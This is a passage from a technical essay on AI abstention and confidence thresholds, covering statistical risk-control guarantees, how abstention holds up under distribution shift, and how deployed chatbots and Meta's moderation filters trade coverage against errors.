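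The method in the second row can exceed its target error rate, even on average. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an example with 25 calibration cases and a 20% target in which its error rate averages 20.8%. They propose a safer version, but a standard high-probability method kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons. So accepting a guarantee that holds only on average doesn't necessarily increase coverage.

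A high-probability guarantee can also mislead when few calibration sets produce a threshold. Suppose a system's true error rate is slightly above the target at every threshold. The procedure will correctly return no threshold at least 95% of the time, but any threshold it does return will have an error rate above the target. The guarantee limits how often this happens across all calibration sets, not just those that produce a threshold.

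Something like this may have happened in the experiments in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026). With a 5% target, one 13-billion-parameter model passed in only 14 of 100 splits of a common-sense test. In those 14, its error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%.

### Individual answers and subgroups

Both kinds of guarantee limit the error rate across all accepted answers. Answers that barely reach the threshold are usually more likely to be wrong than the rest. When Wang, Ye and colleagues loosened a threshold for a 32-billion-parameter model, it accepted about 10 more answers per 100 questions. About 23% of these extra answers were wrong, above the 20% target. The overall error rate was only 7.8%, because very few of the answers accepted under the stricter threshold were wrong.

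A system can also meet its overall error target while making far more errors in a small group. To protect that group, an engineer needs a separate guarantee for it, which requires enough accepted cases from the group. If the group makes up 5% of all cases and the system answers 20% of the group's cases, the engineer must randomly sample and label about 30,000 cases to get 299 accepted ones from the group.

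The guarantee also depends on what the engineer counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as correct if its measured similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) required 0.7. The same 14-billion-parameter model was wrong on 8.8% of trivia questions in the first study and about 19% or more in the second. The studies differed in other ways, but looser grading probably explains much of the gap. A guarantee based on lenient grading may be of little use to someone who needs exact answers.

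### Comparing four methods

COIN and the method of Dong and Shinnou both control the error rate when a system gives one answer or abstains. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) instead gives a set of possible answers and limits the chance that none of them is acceptable. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines abstention with sets of possible labels. It uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that calculate from past cases how large a set must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

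The table gives one result for each method. The first two rows concern the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same common-sense test.

| Method | Target | Error rate on new cases | Coverage | If no threshold meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | At most 15% of answers wrong | 14.2% | At least about 83% | No rule in the main text |
| Dong and Shinnou | At most 5% of answers wrong | 4.4% | 66% | Reports that the target is unattainable |
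| SAFER | At most 14.5% of sets without an acceptable answer | 13.2% | Every question, usually with several answers | Abstains on everything |
| Selective conformal risk control | Average loss of at most 10% on accepted cases | 9.6% | 70%, chosen in advance | Adds labels to the sets |

*COIN* reports that its threshold kept 85% of the model's correct answers, which implies coverage of about 83%. The true figure is probably higher, because the average counts any run that missed the target as having kept no answers. But the target was easy to meet, since the model was wrong on only about 16.5% of the questions without any abstention. Dong and Shinnou's 5% target is harder, and answering two-thirds of the questions at that error rate is useful.

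Their method helped a weaker model much less. A 7-billion-parameter model that got 41% of the common-sense questions wrong never passed at a 5% target and passed on only 34 of 100 splits at 10%. Kotte found that failure was common across a wider range of tasks, including extracting names from text. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, at most 80 passed at targets of up to 20%, mainly because the models made so many errors to begin with.

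Neither COIN nor Dong and Shinnou's experiments follow their proofs exactly. Dong and Shinnou's proof corrects for the number of thresholds, but their experiments omit the correction. They say they test thresholds in a fixed order instead, but their published algorithm keeps testing after a threshold fails, which removes the protection of a fixed order.

COIN's formula accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. Taken literally, it would usually reject every threshold, because the strictest ones accept very few cases, and at a 15% target no threshold can pass with fewer than 19. Elsewhere, the paper describes taking the loosest threshold that passes. The experiments are still evidence that these thresholds work on familiar data, but engineers who want the proven guarantee should apply a correction or stop at the first failure.

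SAFER first finds how many answers a model must generate per question so that at most, say, 5% of questions get no acceptable answer. It then removes doubtful answers, with a separate limit of, say, 10% on the share of the remaining questions that lose every acceptable answer. The combined limit is 5% plus 10% of the other 95%, or 14.5%. In one test on trivia questions, filtering with the 10% limit cut the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5, so a user still has to work out which answer, if any, is right.

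Wang, Fan and Wang claim 95% confidence in the combined limit, but the filtering stage uses a method whose guarantee holds only on average. With a limit of 14.5%, one model's failure rate averaged 13.75% across splits, with a standard deviation of 1.55 percentage points. If those rates follow a bell curve, about three splits in ten exceeded the limit.

Xu and colleagues first choose the share of cases to accept, then make the sets of labels large enough to meet the error target. One version recalculates the threshold for every new case, and its guarantee holds on average. Another calculates the threshold only once, and its guarantee holds with high probability. With at least nine accepted calibration cases, the first version can always meet a 10% error target, if necessary by including every possible label. On small photographs in ten categories, the high-probability version met its target,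 but its sets contained about 2.5 labels on average, which is much less informative than a single answer.

### Exchangeability

All four methods assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the two groups were shuffled together, no one could tell from the cases which ones came from the calibration set.

High-probability bounds such as Clopper–Pearson also need the cases to be independent. In the maths experiment by Lee and colleagues, five models answered the same problems, so one hard problem could cause several errors. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, the upper bounds on the error rate rose. Many answers to a few questions may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of answers to different questions.

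A change in the mix of cases can break a guarantee even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system handles routine and unusual cases, and 90% of the calibration cases are routine. At a threshold fixed in advance, the system answers 20% of each kind. In the calibration set, it answers the following 2,000 cases.

| | Routine answers | Errors | Unusual answers | Errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
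| Calibration | 1,800 | 2 | 200 | 8 | 0.5% |
| In use | 1,000 | About 1 | 1,000 | About 40 | About 2% |

With 10 errors in 2,000 answers, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.85%, so the threshold passes a 1% target. Later, unusual cases become as common as routine ones. The error rate for each kind is unchanged, but the overall rate rises to about 2%, twice the target. A larger calibration set with the old mix would only have made the engineer more confident in the wrong figure. Coverage is still 20%, so monitoring the abstention rate wouldn't reveal the problem. Finding it would take new labelled cases or a record of how the mix had changed.

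## Experiments under distribution shift

Researchers test whether abstention still works when conditions change by setting up a system on one kind of data and trying it on another. They might add artificial cloud to satellite images, or give tweets to a model trained on company filings. In many of these tests, withholding the least confident answers still reduces errors, but it usually helps less than on familiar data. It helps least where the system gets nearly everything wrong.

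### Three ways abstention can fail

The system in the earlier example is right 70% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves with the same spread, its error rate at 20% coverage is 1.3%. Suppose an engineer fixes the threshold at that point and the cases then change.

The new cases may be harder, so that accuracy falls but right outputs score higher than wrong ones as often as before. Or all the scores may rise, so that wrong outputs that used to fall short of the threshold now pass it. Most seriously, the ranking may break down, with wrong outputs starting to score almost as high as right ones. The table gives an example of each.

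| Change | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at old threshold | Error rate at old threshold | Coverage that brings errors back to 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.90 | 20% | 1.3% | 20% |
| Accuracy falls | 40% | 0.90 | 12% | 4.3% | 3% |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 70% | 0.90 | 49% | 5.0% | 20% |
| Only the wrong outputs' scores rise | 70% | 0.60 | 25% | 21% | Practically none |

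If all the scores have risen by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount fully restores performance. If accuracy has fallen, a higher threshold lowers the error rate again, but the system then answers only about 3% of cases, and only a better predictor can recover the rest. If the scores no longer reliably rank correct outputs above wrong ones, changing the threshold does little. In this example, about 14% of even the most confident 1% of outputs are wrong, so the engineer needs a different confidence score or a retrained model.

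Coverage goes up both when all the scores rise and when only the wrong outputs' scores do, so the engineer also needs labelled cases from the new setting to tell which has happened. Without labels, the engineer would naturally raise the threshold until coverage is back at 20%. That would return the error rate to 1.3% in the first case but leave it at about 20% in the second.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports an experiment that cut the number of video frames given to Google's Gemini model to a third. Raising the confidence threshold for answering still reduced errors, but losing two-thirds of the frames lowered the model's confidence only modestly.

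### Damaged photographs and satellite images

Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from a hospital system that had not supplied its training data. As the shift grew, selective accuracy fell further below the perfect-ranking limit. They conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy cases and that the classifiers had begun making wrong predictions with high confidence.

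However, a wider gap doesn't prove that the ranking worsened. In the bell-curve example, the gap at 20% coverage grows from 1.3 to about 8 percentage points when accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, even though the AUROC stays at 0.90. Distinguishing a worse ranking from lower accuracy requires knowing the accuracy at each level of damage.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model using clean images, then added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to about zero as the damage increased. It fell slightly below zero for one model under cloud and three under sensor noise, which means the withheld answers were more accurate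 than the ones given.

Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect ranking, because accuracy also fell. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, and withholding the tenth of answers ranked lowest by a perfect ranking would raise it by 9.3 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15%, and doing the same would raise it by only 1.7 points because most of the wrong answers would remain. A gain near zero is therefore weak evidence about the ranking when almost all answers are wrong.

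The E-AURC also rose, from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud. This measure depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the ranking, so the last column of the table gives it on the scale used earlier for language models, where 0% is a random ranking and 100% is a perfect one.

| Images | Average accuracy | E-AURC | Distance from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 74% |
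| Heaviest motion blur | 47% | 0.148 | 58% |
| Moderate cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 49% |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 29% |

These percentages are rough and probably a little high, because they use accuracies averaged over models and datasets. They suggest that cloud damaged the ranking as well as the accuracy, but that confidence still carried some information. With 85% of answers wrong, this information wasn't enough to make the system useful.

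The scores were also far too high under cloud. On clean images, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. Under moderate cloud, it differed by 40 points for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 24 points for general-purpose ones. Temperature scaling fitted to 400 clean images left these figures almost unchanged. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) had reported the same problem, finding that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed after even a moderate shift.

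Choosing the model with the best calibration on clean images would not have avoided the problem. The 16 models' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean an identical order).

The cloud, noise and blur were artificial. Lehmann and colleagues also trained only the final classifier, so a fully retrained model might behave differently. The heaviest cloud can hide the ground completely, making the image impossible for any system to classify. Models should have low confidence on such images and abstain on nearly all of them, but most of the models remained overconfident.

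### From company filings to tweets

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of abstention just as clearly. The researchers trained a small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings to extract the names of people, organizations and places. They then tested it on roughly 300 sentences each from other filings, financial news, and tweets on general topics, counting a sentence as wrong if the model made any mistake in it.

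| Test text | Sentences with an error | After abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 34.3% | Below 2% at 40% coverage |
| Financial news | 58.8% | About 15–25% at low coverage |
| Tweets | About 95% | No usefully large group with few errors |

Abstention was therefore still worthwhile on news, but someone who needed an error rate of 5% could not have used the answers. On tweets, the system had so few right answers that even with a perfect ranking it could have answered only about 5% of cases without an error. The actual rankings were at best slightly better than random, with an AURC of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with about 0.95 for a random ranking and 0.80 for a perfect one.

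The model's confidence in individual names held up better. The probability of the words in a name had an AUROC of 0.72 on tweets, slightly higher than on news. Keeping the most confident 60% of the extracted names raised the share that were correct from 31% to 43%. Omissions probably explain much of the contrast, since the model found only 24% of the names in the tweets, and its confidence in the names it extracted does not directly measure how many it missed.

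The score that worked best on filings did not work best elsewhere. This table gives the AUROCs for individual names, including results for a BERT model, an older type of language model that labels each word instead of generating text.

| Confidence score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: probability of the label | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen: probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
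| Qwen: probability of the name | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen: agreement among five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The Qwen score that did best on filings did worst on both news and tweets. Zheng and colleagues attribute its decline to the output format. Qwen wrote its answers as structured data, and once it had learned the format, it gave nearly every bracket and label a probability close to 1. These tokens kept the average high even when the names were wrong. BERT's decline resembles one that Kamath, Jia and Liang found in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), an early study in which a model's own probabilities became unreliable outside its training domain.

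Agreement among samples changed least, but on both news and tweets, the names with the highest agreement were no longer the most accurate. The researchers inspected the tweets and found that the model kept mislabelling prominent capitalized words as people or organizations in all five samples. A threshold that requires full agreement would accept these mistakes.

These results all come from very small models. A version with 1.5 billion parameters made fewer mistakes on tweets, but about 86% of its sentences still contained at least one. Zheng and colleagues trained it only once, so the smaller differences between its scores could be due to chance.

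### Code in new programming languages

Output confidence seems much more robust in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, November 2026). Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote solutions to programming problems, and each then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether its own code was correct. The probability of "Yes" served as the confidence score. The researchers compared this score with a probe of the model's internal activations, which they trained on programs in one language and tested on programs in another. The figures are AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests.

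| Score | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Trained probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |

Confidence performed almost as well in the new language, but the probe's lead shrank from 0.119 to 0.035 for Qwen and from 0.163 to almost zero for gpt-oss. This is a point in favour of simple scores, since the probe also needed labelled programs.

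But the design may make confidence look more robust than it is. Apart from choosing a temperature, the researchers did not fit confidence to any language, and both of its averages cover the same three languages (Python, C++ and Java), so the two figures had to be nearly equal. They show that confidence doesn't depend on the language of the training examples, but not that it works equally well on every kind of code. Qwen's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 on a set of mostly algorithmic puzzles and 0.65 on a set of practical tasks that use software libraries.

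A trained score can also fail to transfer to new tasks. The researchers trained a probe on the puzzles to predict whether Qwen's verdicts were right. On the practical tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly below chance, compared with 0.55 for confidence.

A more elaborate predictor did better across languages. To find the small part of Qwen's internal state that controlled its verdict, Campos and colleagues copied parts of the state from one program's evaluation into another's and checked whether the verdict changed. A probe restricted to that part predicted Qwen's verdicts in a new language with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. It had no such advantage for gpt-oss or for predicting whether the program itself was correct.

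The predictors mostly detected difficult problems rather than faulty programs. When ranking different solutions to the same problem in a new language, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 for program correctness. Their scores can still help someone decide which problems need a full test, but are poor for choosing among several solutions.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

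*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) suggests why trained predictors lose so much of their advantage. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

The study compares these predictions with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency measures how strongly it favours any one option:

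consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way, so consistency can't be used to tell a confident error from a confident right answer.

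Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation on the test topics was 0.73, but what their confidence reflected depended on how close the test questions were to the training data. On new arithmetic questions, the predictions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On new medical topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

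Models trained on science or medicine also followed consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on arithmetic, and models trained on arithmetic did the same on science and medicine, so arithmetic itself isn't the explanation. Yax and colleagues also found that the farther a test question was from the most similar training questions, the more the prediction resembled consistency instead of accuracy.

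They interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can learn from its record that it is bad at a particular topic, much as an outside observer could, but this knowledge applies only to similar questions. It can also detect how settled its answer is, which works on any topic. The ability to detect how settled an answer is appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while the knowledge of weak topics developed later and did not carry over.

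This matters most for confident errors. The Qwen model strongly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. Training may therefore teach a model to flag only the kinds of confident error it has already seen. That would fit the results of Phillips and colleagues, whose correctness probe, tested on questions from the same collection as its training questions, gave lower scores to some of Qwen's perfectly consistent trivia errors.

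Consistency is still a useful score when a model is usually right about the things it is sure of. The study reports correlations, not error rates at a given coverage, so it doesn't show how much less effective abstention would be. It also leaves out large models and questions that require step-by-step reasoning.

### Scores and thresholds designed for shift

No method can guarantee a low error rate if it must answer every case and the data can change in any way. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee requires either assuming something about the change or letting the system withhold some answers. Some theoretical methods even let the system reject an entire new dataset. Each practical remedy therefore depends on an assumption about how the new cases resemble the old ones.

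Heng and Soh designed the distance-based scores described earlier to improve the ranking. They report that these scores consistently beat existing ones on images and text when the inputs change but the possible labels don't, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats.

Heng and Soh's proofs that these scores give the best possible ranking need strong assumptions. One version requires the model's internal features to follow bell curves, and another requires the number of training examples to grow without limit. More fundamentally, the best ranking depends on where right and wrong answers fall among the new cases, but Heng and Soh estimate this from the training data. Their scores should help if the new errors resemble the old ones. Heng and Soh also leave open where to set the threshold.

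Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) focus on the confidence threshold in *SHIFT-JEV*. They study language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. A small statistical model computes the confidence score from several signals, including the top probability, its lead over the next option and the number of options. They trained this model on familiar tasks and two datasets that stood in for future shifts, then used part of the same data to certify a threshold. The full method also measures how far each new case is from familiar data and applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar cases.

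The experiments tested two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine kinds of shifted data. Each model was trained three times, which makes 27 tests per model. The target error rate was 10%.

| Method | Tests over the target, small model | Coverage | Tests over the target, larger model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Simpler combined score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
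| Full method | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| Full method's score, strict threshold for every case | 3 of 27 | 33% | 2 of 27 | 53% |

The combined score helped the small model a great deal, although it ranked answers about as well as the other scores did. All of them had an AUROC of about 0.75 for the small model and 0.80 for the larger one. According to Saeed and colleagues, the combined score probably helped because it accounts for the number of options in a task, so one threshold works across more tasks. A single threshold on the top probability doesn't carry over between tasks with different numbers of options, because a 60% probability means something different in a list of four than in a list of 77.

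Treating unfamiliar cases differently added little. Applying the strict threshold to every case missed the target least often, though the researchers noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. The full method never exceeded a 5% target, but only because it answered none of the small model's shifted cases and only 1.4% of the larger model's.

Under some shifts, every method failed. The small model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 topics and financial tweets into 20. Even among the 5% of answers it was most confident in, 30% to 60% were wrong, so no confidence threshold could have made its answers reliable.

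### Detecting a shift

A system could also monitor its cases for signs of change and become more cautious when it detects them. Saeed and colleagues simulated this with streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 cases that included shifted ones. When all the later cases came from a new subject or included requests that fitted none of the options, the best detectors raised an alarm in 97% to 100% of streams, usually within 13 cases. These detectors tracked either the combined confidence score or the distance from familiar data.

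The same detectors almost never detected a change in how common each class was, because each case still looked familiar. A test that compared the model's recent mix of answers with its usual mix detected 95% of these changes for the small model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 cases. It raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively, above its 5% target.

An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the error rate has gone up. In these experiments, the change in class mix did little harm to accuracy, so many of the alarms would have been unnecessary. Errors can also increase without setting off an alarm. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, every answer was wrong, but the distance measure did not change because it depended only on the question text. The full method still answered about 60% of those cases.

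Using a stricter threshold after an alarm helped in most streams, but not always enough. On a test of academic and professional knowledge, the share of streams with more than 10% errors fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. The share rose from 20% to 38% for the small model on requests that might fit none of the options. There, the stricter threshold cut coverage from 14% to about 5% without making the remaining answers safer.

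Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for shift in a model's internal representation of an image, because confidence stays high when it should fall. Zheng and colleagues propose screening out severe shifts first and using confidence only on the cases that remain. Neither group tested its proposal.

### Fresh labels

Labelled cases from the new setting can repair both the threshold and the model. For each new subject, Saeed and colleagues used 300 labelled cases to retrain the model and 160 others to set a new threshold, again with a 10% error target. The table shows the results of one training run. With the old threshold, which was certified only on the original tasks, the system would have withheld every answer in all six rows.

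| New cases | Model | Accuracy on all cases | Coverage with new threshold | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that may fit no option | Small | 89% | 44.5% | 4.5% |
| Requests that may fit no option | Larger | 96% | 67% | 3.5% |
| Bank messages | Small | 56% | 0% | No answers |
| Bank messages | Larger | 68% | 0% | No answers |
| Financial tweets | Small | 60% | 1.2% | 40% |
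| Financial tweets | Larger | 70% | 7.3% | 27% |

For the requests, the old threshold had become too strict, and the new one made the system useful again. On bank messages, retraining roughly tripled the small model's accuracy, but the system still couldn't meet the target on enough answers to certify a threshold. In a separate test, the researchers' check rejected the update when they used 75 labelled messages, while using 150 raised accuracy from 18% to 40% and using 300 raised it to 47%.

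The results on tweets show the danger of setting a threshold with so few cases. The small model got two of its five answers wrong and the larger one got six of 22 wrong, although both thresholds had passed certification. After retraining, the small model's error rate on its original tasks also exceeded the target, at 11.6%. More labels would make the thresholds more dependable, but only while new cases remain exchangeable with the labelled ones, so labelling has to continue if the inputs keep changing.

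## Abstention in deployed AI systems

Several AI products now answer or act less often, and most of them make fewer mistakes as a result. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from abstention, because other changes came at the same time. A new chatbot that declines more questions usually also has more knowledge than the one it replaces. Meta rewrote its rules on hateful speech in the same month that it set its filters to remove posts only at higher confidence.

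### Why chatbots guess

Many tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is why models keep making up facts. Developers optimize their models to do well on these tests, and a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always answers, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 it would have to guess, it gets 60 right and none wrong, but scores lower on accuracy. Deducting a point for each wrong answer makes abstaining score higher, with 60 points compared with about 28 for guessing. As in Chow's rule, a larger deduction raises the chance of being right needed to justify answering,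 from above 50% for one point to above 80% for four.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They think adding more hallucination tests would do little while the leaderboards that developers compete on still reward guessing. This seems to explain correctly why a model that could abstain often doesn't. But better scoring only rewards abstention. The model still needs a way to identify its wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors wherever a model can't distinguish false statements from facts.

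### What released chatbots get wrong

OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half.

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. Together, the two figures determine the error rate among the answers the model gave. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. That implies it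 got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so roughly 7% of the answers it gave were wrong.

The table does the same for three other models. The May figures are less certain because they come from a compilation, CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026). Here, partly right answers on AA-Omniscience count as no answer.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among answers |
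|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| AA-Omniscience, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 19% | 34% | 29% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

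On SimpleQA, the older model answered 75% of questions wrongly and the newer model 26%. The error rate among the questions they answered fell much less, from 76% to 54%, so most of the newer model's answers were still wrong. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. If the two models were about equally able to answer the questions, nearly all the questions the newer one declined were ones it would have got wrong. We can't be sure of that, because the models are different and there is no record of how the newer one would have answered the questions it declined.

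A model can give fewer wrong answers without its answers being any more reliable. In the May figures, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on fewer questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also answered fewer, and about 29% of the answers each model gave were wrong. Even a model that abstained at random would give fewer wrong answers.

The autumn figures are more encouraging. Gemini 4 Carbon answered nearly two-thirds of the questions with an error rate of about 7%, on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, with both measured against giving no answer. The figures don't show which model ranks its answers better,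 because they give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Fable might match Carbon's error rate if it abstained as often.

The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide. On the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the lowest rate was 1%, for a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but since its net score was outside the top three, it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly.

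Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the best of 40 models scored 13, and only four scored above zero. Google's net score later rose by 21 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, with about 18 points coming from fewer wrong answers and 3 from more right ones. Removing easy questions makes the gain in knowledge look smaller than it was, though, and Carbon probably got some questions right that an older model would have got wrong. These are also all test questions, and the error rate on what people actually ask a chatbot could be higher or lower.

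### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). When a moderation filter abstains, the post stays up unless a person or another system removes it. A higher threshold should therefore reduce mistaken removals but leave more harmful posts online.

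Meta's reports since then cover both. They measure harmful content by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The table gives the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook, where the increase was largest.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | One or two in every ten removals | 0.06–0.07% |
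| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher |
| Summer 2025 | Worldwide, under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Late 2025 | Rate steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Spring 2026 | Worldwide, about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The first two US figures, from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), count mistakes and don't give the error rate among removals. Meta was also removing less content. If a company makes 15 mistakes in 100 removals and then halves both numbers, it makes fewer mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals of hateful content fell to their lowest level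 since 2018 and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter. Meta's estimate of its earlier mistakes excluded its actions against large spam attacks, so the spam figures can't be compared directly with it.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) is the first to report the error rate itself, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta estimated that 80% to 90% had been correct before the change, so the error rate may have fallen by half or hardly at all, depending on where in that range it started. The later figures are also worldwide, while the large reductions were in the United States. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, so Instagram has improved since the first measurement.

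The change probably caused some of the harm. Meta attributed the first rise in violent content partly to more people sharing it and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes. It attributed the second rise only to those efforts, and says it has since taken steps to limit the damage. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta attributed to a surge in March.

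The prevalence of violent content has roughly tripled since 2024, but the increase can't all be attributed to the higher threshold. In mid-2025, Meta retrained the reviewers who label the sample posts, which raised the measured prevalence of several kinds of content. Meta attributes the 2026 increase to world events. It also announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help measure prevalence from then on, so the latest figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones either.

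The threshold was also only one of many changes. Meta stopped scanning for less serious violations and waited for users to report them. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, added more signals to others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It also relaxed its rules. EFF, a US digital rights group, notes that the new policy dropped a ban on comparing people to objects or filth based on characteristics such as race or religion. A post that Meta no longer forbids can't count as harmful content left up. For this reason, SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, argues that the stable prevalence figures probably don't reflect what is happening on the platforms.

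More recently, Meta has begun replacing its older classifiers. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If these gains hold more widely, some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better predictions rather than more abstention. Meta could measure the effect of the threshold alone by applying the old threshold to a random sample of posts, without removing them, and having people check the posts on which the old and new thresholds disagree. Its reports don't include such a test.

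### Scans that no radiologist reads

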